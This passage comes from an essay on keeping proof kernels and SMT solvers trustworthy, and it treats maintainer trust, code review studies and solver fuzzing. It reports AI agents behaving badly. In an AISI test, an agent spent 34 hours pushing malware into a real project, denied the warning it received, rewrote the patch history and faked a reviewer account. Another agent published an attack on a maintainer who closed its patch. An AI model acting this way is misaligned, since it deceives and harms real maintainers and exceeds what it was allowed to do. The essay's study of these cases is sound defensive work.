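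That number can be much smaller than the number of people with commit rights. Jazzband (2026), a cooperative that maintained 84 Python projects, let all 3,135 of its members push code, but every project transfer and change to publishing permissions still went through its founder, Jannis Leidel. Volunteers offered to help run it over the years, and he blames himself for not giving them a structure to work in. In March 2026 he stopped accepting members and announced that the group would close. One reason he gave was the flood of AI-generated patches, which meant he could no longer safely give push access to everyone who joined.

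A verifier project would probably not grant commit rights as freely as xz did. But its maintainers might be more tempted by a contributor like Jia Tan, because so few people can write a correct kernel patch. An overworked expert who finally gets competent help has good reason to want more.

### What coding agents have done so far

Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, needed more than a year of real work to get commit rights. A coding agent can write small, useful patches for many projects at once, and one operator can run many agents under different names. The wait is harder to shorten, but an operator can build up the histories of 50 accounts over the same period.

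People were padding their contribution records before AI agents became common, for example by commenting on long-closed patches. In early 2026, an account called Kai Gritun, apparently run by an AI agent, got harmless patches accepted by several projects while advertising paid help with setting up agents. The security company Socket interpreted this as an attempt to build a reputation. The patches passed human review and some were improvements, so the maintainers weren't wrong to merge them, but the resulting record was not evidence of who was behind the account.

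The best-documented case of an agent pressing a maintainer comes from a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had agents try to break into simulated company networks. It gave them internet access and turned off some of their usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that some agents took sustained action against real people. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real GitHub project would give it a way into the test network, then spent 34 hours trying to get malware into the project through a patch that also fixed a real bug.

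A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, rewrote the patch's history, and used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer closed the patch anyway, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

The second account did roughly the job that Kumar and Ens did for Tan, but within hours instead of months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. A mistake in the instructions had made the exercise very hard, and perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules, so it is hard to say how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and reported that newer models began the same attack far less often when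 it replayed the situation.

In another case, this one outside a test, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a patch from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires human involvement in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually from people who had read its post but not his account.

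The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and claimed to have supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". In a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that there was no agent. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a maintainer deciding whether to give in.

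The evidence is weaker for an incident at RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems suspended new sign-ups in May 2026 because of apparently malicious activity. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers believe OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI was still investigating in September.

None of these reports describes an agent that earned commit rights and then abused them. That remains a prediction, as does Shambaugh's warning that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. But agents are already making maintainers' work harder. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes their inboxes filling up with AI-written security reports that lack specific details. Collin handed over xz because he was overloaded, and more maintainers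 may now be overloaded too.

### Two-person approval and signatures

If xz had required a second person to approve every merge, Tan couldn't have added the test files alone. But the second person would have been Collin, and he may have missed one harmful change. On February 28, 2024, a subtle typo stopped xz from using Landlock, a Linux sandbox feature. The project's history lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks he probably overlooked the typo, though Tan could have forged the entry. Collin would also have had to judge binary files that no one could read. Approving merges wouldn't have covered the extra script in the archive, so a second person would have had to check the release too.

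Even when nobody is attacking, the rule makes a project with two experts wait whenever one is ill or busy, and a project with one expert can't follow it at all. Adding a less qualified approver would satisfy the rule only formally. AI agents make compliance easier to fake, because one operator may control both the author's and the approver's accounts. For a proof kernel, the rule is probably worth the delay if both people understand the kernel and there is good reason to think they are independent of each other.

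A digital signature on a commit or release shows only that somebody with a particular secret key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In an email to a Fedora list, Persson noted that Fedora's package had included Tan's public key since May 2023. He saw two possible explanations: the attacker had been preparing for a long time, or somebody had stolen an honest developer's key and accounts. Tan's signatures were valid, as they would have been in either case.

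Signing did help with the cleanup, because Collin could state that he had created every archive that carried his signature, which separated his releases from Tan's. Signing takes little work beyond looking after the keys, so a verifier project has good reason to require it, as long as nobody treats a valid signature as a sign of good intentions.

### Vouching and limits on newcomers

Some projects now want a known contributor to vouch for a stranger. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a system for this by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto. People can't contribute until someone vouches for them, and contributors can also "denounce" someone to block them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

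A vouching requirement would have stopped the second account in the AISI case from counting as support, if no trusted contributor had vouched for it. It wouldn't have stopped Tan, because Collin was the obvious person to ask and was already telling people how helpful Tan had been. Vouching also gives attackers more people to target, since they need to persuade only the least careful person who can vouch.

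Other projects limit newcomers directly. OpenAI's coding tool Codex stopped taking uninvited patches in January 2026, according to *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*. GitHub lets a project accept patches only from its collaborators or turn off patches completely. In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub explains that it made these restrictions optional because they can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

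Since June, projects have also been able to cap how many patches an outsider has open at once. In October, GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts above a chosen age or with a chosen number of merged patches. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that these measures reduce the volume of bad submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. That seems right, because Tan would eventually have qualified for either exemption, and so would a patient operator's agents. The exemptions do no harm if they only let someone submit more patches, but they would be a poor basis for granting commit rights.

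GitHub also lets projects stop outsiders from reporting problems. A verifier project that does this could miss serious bugs. In 2026, Trail of Bits and Selsam at OpenAI both reported ways to prove False in Lean, and neither was on the Lean FRO's staff.

### Paying maintainers

Chiang thinks open source projects mainly lack patch reviewers and careful management of permissions. Funding can help with both. A paid maintainer has time to read a stranger's patch and can more easily ignore someone like Kumar. A funded project can also train a second expert before the first one burns out.

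Paying independent experts to review patches is a slow remedy, since learning a proof kernel well enough to judge them takes time, and the salary has to continue afterwards. Donations may not be enough. Collin opened a donations account in January 2025, more than two and a half years after telling the mailing list that xz was an unpaid hobby. Jazzband says 60% of maintainers are still unpaid, and Leidel said publicly in 2021 that the group couldn't last without serious funding. An employer can also cut the budget or hire the wrong person. Still, if guaranteed-safe AI came to depend on a few kernels, paying two or three independent experts for each would be a small part of its total cost.

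### Would checking identities help?

A project could ask contributors to prove who they are. The usual objection is that this would drive away honest strangers, including people with good reasons to use a pseudonym, and still wouldn't stop an attacker with enough patience or money. The objection seems right for ordinary patches, especially when a program can check the result.

Few people need commit rights to a proof kernel, so a project can reserve them for people whom the other maintainers have met and worked with over a long period, while still taking patches, tests and bug reports from anyone. This excludes far fewer strangers than applying the same rule to all contributors would. It also hinders someone running a hundred accounts, who would need a different person to meet the maintainers for each one.

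A contributor who is a real person could still be working for an intelligence agency, and a thief could take over the account of somebody the project has known for years. Chiang notes that the Shai-Hulud worm, like the xz backdoor, spread through releases from developer accounts that people already trusted. So even a well-known maintainer's kernel patch needs another competent reader. In the AISI case, the bystander didn't need to know who was behind the account to see that the patch contained malware.

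## Reviewing the patch, and what reviewers miss

A second expert makes a kernel patch safer only if they notice its flaws. In studies of code review, mostly on web applications and ordinary open source projects, people missed many flaws, especially when nobody had told them what to look for. AI reviewers have improved quickly, but they still miss many bugs and raise false alarms.

### What the reviewer has to establish

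Most reviewers ask whether a patch does what its author intended and whether the code will be easy to maintain. For a soundness-critical change, the reviewer also has to establish that no input can make the patched verifier accept something false.

Take Copilot's rule for Z3 that simplifies mod(mod(x, y), y) to mod(x, y) unless y is zero. A reviewer would need to establish that:

- the rule holds for every x and every nonzero y, including negative numbers
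- the code applies the rule only when it knows that y isn't zero, which is harder if y is a variable
- no other part of the solver reuses the result in a case where y could be zero
- a test would fail if somebody later removed the condition.

Sometimes the problem is missing code, as in Lean's issue #14484. Reviewers usually read a diff of the lines a patch adds and removes, and a check that the author forgot doesn't appear there.

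### Experiments with planted security flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested 146 reviewers who didn't know the study was about security. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed one of two versions of a Java patch, about 140 lines long, for managing employees' vacations. One version pasted a user's input straight into a database query, a textbook mistake that lets an attacker run their own queries. The other didn't check the range of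 a number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the patch contained a vulnerability, but not what type, and let them look again.

| | Textbook mistake | Missing range check |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

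Both flaws come from failing to check input, and similar changes would fix them. The difference is probably that developers have seen the first one many times. Most participants didn't find the missing range check even when they knew something was wrong, and that flaw is the closer of the two to the missing check in Lean's kernel.

The warning may not explain all of the improvement, since participants also got a second look at the code. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects by randomly assigning 150 developers different instructions. The patch had two vulnerabilities. It revealed sensitive information in an error message and used an outdated method to protect passwords. Participants were to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. Of the 33 who got no special instructions, one found the first vulnerability and seven found the second. Of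 the 41 told to focus on security, 19 found the first and 25 found the second.

Two more groups got the same instruction plus a security checklist, and one group's checklist was tailored to this patch. Neither group did significantly better than the group with the instruction alone. The instruction raised detection rates from 3% to 46% and from 21% to 61%, a very large effect for one sentence. Braz and colleagues describe it as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of detection rates.

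A verifier project could easily copy this by asking the reviewer of each kernel patch to look for a way to prove False. The gain would probably be smaller, because people who review proof kernels presumably already think about soundness. About half of the reviewers who were looking for security flaws still missed the first one.

### Patch size, workload and expertise

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes earlier research on patches written by people, which found that the share of useful review comments falls as a patch touches more files. Comments also become more useful over a reviewer's first year. Parts of a program tend to have more defects after release if fewer of their changes were reviewed, or if many of their reviewers had no expertise in that part. Review quality is also associated with reviewers' workload, which is a concern for projects with a backlog like Rust's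 1,281 open patches. These are correlations, and some may have other causes. For example, difficult code could have both more bugs and fewer people who understand it.

Farrag also studied 92,042 review comments on agents' patches in 2,034 projects. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named existing code outside the patch, such as a function the agent should have used. The true share is probably higher, since the method misses many references. The odds of a comment naming such code were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Patches by people showed a similar pattern, so the problem doesn't seem specific to agents. These results suggest that a reviewer who knows only the changed lines can't make some of the comments a good review needs.

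This evidence supports keeping kernel patches small and having people who know the whole kernel review them. None of these studies shows how small a patch must be for reviewers to find its errors reliably.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment on Linux

The developers in the experiments above had agreed to take part. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested Linux maintainers without asking them, to see whether someone could get vulnerabilities into open source software by sending patches that looked like small, helpful fixes. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" and argued in a paper released in February 2021 that the attack was practical.

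The University of Minnesota researchers had sent five patches from two accounts under false names, according to LWN, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another turned out to be correct although the researchers had meant it to be faulty. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of the three, though not always because they had noticed the bug. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reviewed the case and confirmed that none of the deliberately faulty code reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Three patches are far too few to estimate how often such an attack would work.

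The researchers had experimented on people without their consent, deceived them about who was writing, and used up their time. The dispute escalated in April 2021, when patches from a separate Minnesota project annoyed Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees Linux's stable releases. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that he banned contributions from the university. The Linux Foundation and its board demanded that the researchers list all the faulty patches and withdraw the paper. The researchers apologized, disclosed the patches and withdrew the paper.

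The board's May report recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the Linux community, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologized again and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

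The cleanup produced better evidence about review than the experiment did. Linux developers went back over 435 earlier commits from the university, nearly all of them sent in good faith. The board's report lists 39 faulty commits that still needed fixing and another 25 that later commits had already fixed. About one in seven of the patches that maintainers had accepted was therefore faulty. The rate for Linux as a whole may be quite different, because many of these patches came out of research projects on finding bugs. But these were mostly honest patches that looked like small fixes, written by people who didn't know the code well, and maintainers now get similar patches from coding agents.

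### How people review agents' patches

Much of the research on agents' patches uses a dataset of GitHub pull requests (proposed patches) described in *AIDev* (2026). Most studies use a subset of 33,596 patches by five agents, from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. These patches date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so the agents that wrote them were much weaker than current ones.

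Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, compared security-related patches in this subset with the rest. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) considered only projects with at least 500 stars. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only patches that had a comment or review from someone other than their creator, and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked at bug fixes by four of the agents, leaving out OpenAI's Codex. The share that maintainers accepted depends a lot on these choices:

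| Patches by agents | Number | Share merged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, not related to security | 30,154 | 77.3% | Siddiq and colleagues |
| Closed, related to security | 1,130 | 61.5% | Siddiq and colleagues |
| Closed, in projects with at least 500 stars | 11,048 | 61.3% | *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* |
| By Copilot, with a response from someone else | 2,194 | 68.0% | *Comparing AI Coding Agents* |
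| Bug fixes by agents other than Codex | 3,225 | At most 53.6% | *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* |

Codex wrote about 65% of the patches, and half of all the patches come from just 22 projects. The median time from opening to closing was about seven minutes for patches unrelated to security, and about one minute for those Codex wrote. A minute is too short to review a patch carefully. In many cases, the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request, but the data can't show this.

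Security-related patches received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, and their median time to closing was 3.9 hours. Maintainers also rejected them more often, but Siddiq and colleagues found that this was mostly because they were larger. Among patches with short or medium-length descriptions, security made no significant difference to acceptance. Among those with long descriptions, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security-related patches and 60.2% of the others. Description length is only a rough measure of a patch's size, though. In the same projects, maintainers merged 79.2% of security-related patches written by people.

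In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) found 675 security-related patches among the same agents' work, where Siddiq and colleagues had found 1,293, so what counts as a security patch is a matter of judgment. Some of the 675 introduced weaknesses, such as letting an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The quality of the commit messages had little effect on whether maintainers accepted the patches.

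A patch can also go through without any human comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agents' patches. Of the patches with a review, 58.8% had reviews only from AI, 10.1% only from people, and the rest from both. In a comparison with patches by people in the same projects, the rates of human review were similar, with at least one person reviewing about 30% of the agents' patches and about 31% of the others. The content of the comments differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' patches were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on patches by people.

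Practice seems to be changing quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged patches, from a different collection of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged patches had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for patches by people. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined the agent's patch was the developer who had asked for it. For patches by people, only the author had examined the code in 21.5% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents' patches can appear to get more or less independent review than other patches, depending on whether the developer who ran the agent is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

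For a proof kernel, that developer should probably count as the author, because their understanding of the patch may come from the agent's explanation and they have an interest in getting it merged. Rust's rules also treat the developer as the author, since the rules require both an author and a reviewer who fully understand the code.

Agents very rarely approve patches themselves. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an automated approver for only 54 merged patches, or 0.24%. In 33 of these, a person had finished reviewing before a bot merged the patch. Reviewing an agent's work can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

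These studies measure what maintainers did with the patches, not whether their decisions were right. A high acceptance rate could mean that agents write good code or that reviewers miss the agents' mistakes. To tell which, researchers need to know which patches contained bugs.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. They traced each bug back to the patch that introduced it, then gave an AI reviewer that patch and the project as it stood at the time, without telling it that there was a bug. The reviewer succeeded if one of its five most serious comments described the bug. The test had 1,000 patches from 98 open source projects and 800 from private projects at a large company.

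The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the open source projects, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people had noticed only afterwards. The second figure is especially encouraging because the original reviewers had missed all of those bugs. But it covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, and a soundness bug in a verifier can go unnoticed for years.

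The AI reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on the company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They also had more trouble with large patches and with bugs that they could find only by connecting distant parts of the code. Sometimes they trusted a misleading description or comment. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in fewer than 10% of their steps. When the prompt encouraged them to explore more, results improved by up to 5.8% and the cost rose by about 10%.

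This test doesn't count false alarms. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 15 AI review tools and found a median precision of 63.4%, so about a third of a typical tool's comments counted as wrong or unhelpful. The median recall, or share of known problems found, was 35.5%. Tools with higher recall tend to have lower precision. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 48.9%, but the second-lowest precision, at 51.2%. These figures may be too low. In another part of the benchmark, several unrelated tools sometimes raised the same supposed false alarm, and many of the most common of these turned out to be real bugs that the human labelers had missed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be wrong.

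Linux developers disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory management code, wants to make an AI reviewer called Sashiko a required step there, citing its hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objects that this figure is for whole reviews (*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, 2026). If one of a review's five comments is right, the review counts as a hit, but somebody still has to read and reject the other four. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) replied that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable. He added that human reviewers raise false alarms too, "we just call them questions instead". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his recent sets of patches.

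AI comments may not make human reviewers better at finding serious problems. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews to help them. They found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The AI comments changed where they looked. This could do harm in a kernel review if an expert spent an hour on small complaints instead of thinking about the logic.

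### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of bugs get past both (0.3 × 0.3), but if they always miss the same bugs, 30% still get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI author and an AI reviewer from the same family are closer to the second case, because they were trained on similar data. It adds that a reviewer that sees only the code can't check it against what it was supposed to do.

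*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. The work included code, tutorials and presentation scripts and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Of the errors that at least one review found, both found 52.2% when the same model did both reviews and between 37% and 46% when different models did.

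So two reviews by the same model share somewhat more mistakes than reviews by different models, but far from all of them. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews, and the planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

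*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could recognize their own mistakes. Ten models rewrote old code in a modern style, and in 262 cases the new program behaved differently from the old one. When asked whether the behavior was the same, the models wrongly approved 83 of these (31.7%). Seventy-five of the 83 involved how programs handle numbers, which is a worry for SMT solvers and for the arithmetic in Lean's kernel. Five of the models approved almost none of their own errors, while the other five approved between 20% and all of them. The model that made the most errors approved none, so a model's skill at writing code did not reliably predict whether it could review its own work.

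A project that wants an AI reviewer for agents' patches would therefore be wise to test the model it plans to use on known bugs from the project's own history. Choosing a different model from the one that wrote the patch is an easy precaution, but there is still little evidence that it helps.

### How much of this applies to a proof kernel?

The percentages probably don't carry over. The participants in the security experiments were reviewing unfamiliar code, usually in one sitting and for a small donation to charity. A kernel maintainer knows the code well, can take days over a patch, and has a written description of the logic to compare it with. The kernel is also small enough for one person to learn all of it, which removes some of the difficulty of reviewing a large project. Z3 has fewer of these advantages because it is much bigger.

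On the other hand, the errors are harder to recognize. Many developers know from experience that pasting user input into a database query is dangerous, but few people have seen enough kernel bugs to spot them as easily. A missing condition in a rule about nested inductive types looks like ordinary code. Web developers did badly even on a missing range check, which takes no special mathematics to understand.

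The kernels' history suggests that expert review isn't enough. Skilled people have always maintained Lean's kernel, yet AI-assisted searches found several soundness bugs in it over a few weeks in 2026. Nobody has published how many other errors reviewers caught before merging, so we can't calculate what share they miss.

The results for AI reviewers are even harder to apply. The test by Yang and colleagues covers Python, Rust, C#, Java and JavaScript or TypeScript, but Lean's kernel and Z3 are written in C++. The private company code is probably the nearest comparison, and there reviewers needed to know more about the project and did worse. The models are also improving so fast that figures from early 2026 are already out of date.

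False alarms from an AI reviewer may matter less for a verifier than for most software. If the reviewer suspects that a patch lets Lean prove False, the maintainer can ask it for the proof and run it. If it suspects that a patch makes Z3 wrongly report a formula as unsatisfiable, the maintainer can ask for values that satisfy the formula. When time is short, the maintainer can ignore complaints that come without an example, though some of these will be right. The maintainer can't check as quickly a report that the reviewer found nothing, so such a report is a weak reason to merge a kernel patch.

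## Testing the patched verifier for false proofs

After reading a patch, a maintainer can run the patched verifier on tests. Ordinary tests are good at catching a patch that breaks something. If a change to Lean's kernel makes it reject valid proofs, for example, rechecking Mathlib will probably show this in under an hour. But a kernel that accepted every file would pass the same test, because Mathlib has no false proofs for it to reject.

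SMT solvers have the same problem. If a program is correct, the formula describing a failure is unsatisfiable. A solver that always answered "unsatisfiable" would therefore pass every test in an archive of correct programs.

To catch a soundness bug, the maintainer needs a false proof that the patched checker accepts, or a satisfiable formula that the patched solver reports as unsatisfiable. Someone also has to know the right answer, and the usual way to find it for a hard formula is to run a solver. *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) lists the lack of an independent answer as one of the main difficulties in testing solvers. This is less of a problem for proof checkers, since any accepted proof of False is an error.

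### Past bugs as tests

The simplest source of such tests is the verifier's record of past soundness bugs. When developers fix a bug, they can save the input that exposed it and run every later version on that input. This reliably catches a patch that brings the bug back.

Saved tests are less effective against new bugs. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, note that Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, both had extensive collections of saved tests. They still found a satisfiable formula that CVC4 reported as unsatisfiable. CVC4's developers traced this soundness bug, which none of the saved tests had caught, to their own recent changes.

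Formulas that exposed old solver bugs can also help testers find new ones. *Validating SMT Solvers via Skeleton Enumeration Empowered by Historical Bug-Triggering Inputs* presents HistFuzz, which builds new formulas from the structure of those old ones. It found 111 confirmed new bugs in Z3 and cvc5, 108 of which the developers have fixed. Parts of a solver that have had bugs before seem worth testing again.

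### Comparing two solvers

If two solvers give contradictory answers for the same formula, at least one is wrong, so a tester can find errors without knowing the correct answer in advance. The tester mainly needs a large supply of unusual formulas.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, get these by changing the operators in existing formulas. One of their examples starts with this formula about a real number a:

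2a/a > a·a > 1

Their tool, OpFuzz, changed ">" to "=" and then changed the multiplication a·a to the division a/a:

2a/a = a/a = 1

If a isn't zero, the first term is 2 and the formula fails. If a is zero, both terms are 0/0. The SMT standard lets division by zero have any value, so 0/0 can be 1 and the formula is satisfiable. Z3 answered "unsatisfiable". (Copilot's rule for remainders in Z3 needed its exception for zero because of the same feature of the standard.)

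The mutation is "type-aware" because OpFuzz swaps an operator only for one that takes and returns the same kinds of value. Changing ">" to "×" would put a number where the formula needs something true or false, and the solver would reject the formula before trying to solve it. OpFuzz has at most 212 lines of code.

Comparing two solvers' results misses any error that both make. It also requires a second solver that supports the same features, which is a problem for code that only one project has.

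### Generating formulas with a known answer

Semantic fusion avoids the need for a second solver. Winterer, Zhang and Su illustrate it with two easy formulas:

- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

Both have solutions, such as x = 2 and y = −1. The tester now adds a variable z, meant to equal x + y. This makes x the same as z − y, and y the same as z − x, so the tester can replace some of the x's and y's:

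x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The new formula mixes x and y in a way the originals didn't, which gives the solver more to do. The tester already knows that x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 is a solution, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" would be wrong.

Fusing two unsatisfiable formulas is a little harder, since a free choice of z could create a solution. The tester prevents this by adding the constraint z = x + y to the new formula. It uses these formulas to find wrong "satisfiable" answers.

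*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) describes STORM, a tool that looks only for wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. STORM takes an existing formula, picks values for the variables, and works out which parts of the formula are true for those values. It then combines the parts with "and" and "not", keeping track of whether each combination is true. The new formula includes the true combinations and the negations of the false ones, so the chosen values always satisfy it.

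Suppose A is true and B is false. Then B is false, and so is "not-A and B". Putting "not" in front of both and adding A gives:

not-B, and not (not-A and B), and A

One of Z3's simplification procedures wrongly found a formula unsatisfiable. The shorter, equivalent formula "not-B and A" didn't trigger the bug, so a developer who simplified the original before saving it as a test could easily have ended up with a test that missed the bug.

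STORM first generated a 194-line version of this formula, then reduced it to 17 lines before the bug report. The developer of the procedure thought the formula came from a program he had written for his PhD, so STORM's formulas can evidently look realistic.

### How many bugs did these tools find?

The three tools all date from 2019 and 2020:

| Tool | Method | Solvers | Bugs found | Wrong answers among them |
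|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | Semantic fusion | Z3 and CVC4 | 45 confirmed | 29 |
| STORM | Formulas true for chosen values | Seven solvers | 29 | 29 |
| OpFuzz | Operator mutation and comparison | Z3 and CVC4 | 819 confirmed | 184 |

The counts in the last column aren't quite comparable across rows. The papers on YinYang and OpFuzz use "soundness bug" for both wrong "satisfiable" and wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. STORM's 29 bugs are all wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, the dangerous kind for someone verifying a program.

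OpFuzz found 157 soundness bugs in Z3 in a year. People had reported fewer than 150 between April 2015 and October 2019, nearly all of them found through programs that used Z3. Most of the 819 bugs OpFuzz found in total appeared with the solvers' default settings.

These numbers are for old versions, and the developers have fixed most of the bugs. Testing continued, and by July 2024 Winterer and his coauthors had reported 1,825 bugs in Z3 and CVC4 or cvc5, including 483 soundness bugs, of which the developers had fixed 349. Of the 18 soundness bugs that one of the later methods found in CVC4's default mode, seven were at least two years old and had survived all the earlier testing campaigns.

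ET, the last tool in Winterer's thesis, goes through formulas in order of size, starting with the smallest, instead of choosing them at random. Its results suggest that recent versions of both solvers are correct more often, although newer releases of Z3 are slower.

### Testing new features with generators written by an LLM

Most of these tools rely on hand-written rules about which formulas to build. When developers add a feature to a solver, somebody has to extend the rules before the tools can test it properly. This matters for patches because the maintainer wants to test the new code. For example, when Copilot added the "choice" operator to Z3, an existing generator without rules for the operator couldn't have produced a formula that used it.

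Language models can write test formulas for new features directly, but earlier attempts produced invalid formulas about half the time and needed a lot of computation. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead has the model write a program that generates the formulas. The model reads a feature's documentation, summarizes its grammar, and writes a generator that follows it. The tool tries 20 sample formulas on several solvers and sends any error messages back to the model, repeating this up to ten times. After that, the generator runs without the model.

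The generator produces only small pieces of formulas. The tool removes some parts of existing formulas and puts the new pieces in the gaps. Existing formulas contain constructions that the documentation for a feature may not mention, and these can be needed to trigger a bug. One bug in cvc5's code for sequences appeared only if the formula began with "there exists an integer f", even though f appeared nowhere else in it.

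Sun and colleagues found 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5. The developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 when the paper came out. Some of the bugs were in recently added features and in extensions that only one of the solvers has. The count includes bugs other than wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, such as the sequence example, in which cvc5 rejected a valid solution.

### The cvc5 finite-field bug

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a case from early 2026 of the kind of error these methods need to catch. TBTL found the error while testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs. Such programs let someone prove a claim without revealing the private data behind it, and some protect large amounts of cryptocurrency. NAVe translates the programs into equations over a finite field, a number system in which values wrap around at a prime number, and gives the equations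 to cvc5.

During testing, cvc5 called a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. TBTL gradually reduced the formula to five lines, which amount to one equation:

2w₀ + w₁ = 4

This has obvious solutions, such as w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0.

The error was in a shortcut for binary numbers. If w₀ and w₁ are bits, meaning 0 or 1, then w₁ + 2w₀ is a two-digit binary number, so it is at most 3 and cannot equal 4. In general, an n-digit binary number is less than 2ⁿ. The solver applied this rule to expressions of this form without checking that the variables were bits, and here they could take any value.

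The code tested whether the variables were bits, but the test came a few lines too late and guarded a different step. The fix moved six lines inside that test. Alex Ozdemir, one of the split solver's original authors, reviewed the fix, which became part of cvc5 on February 27. The five-line formula is now a regression test, so a later patch that moved the lines back should fail it.

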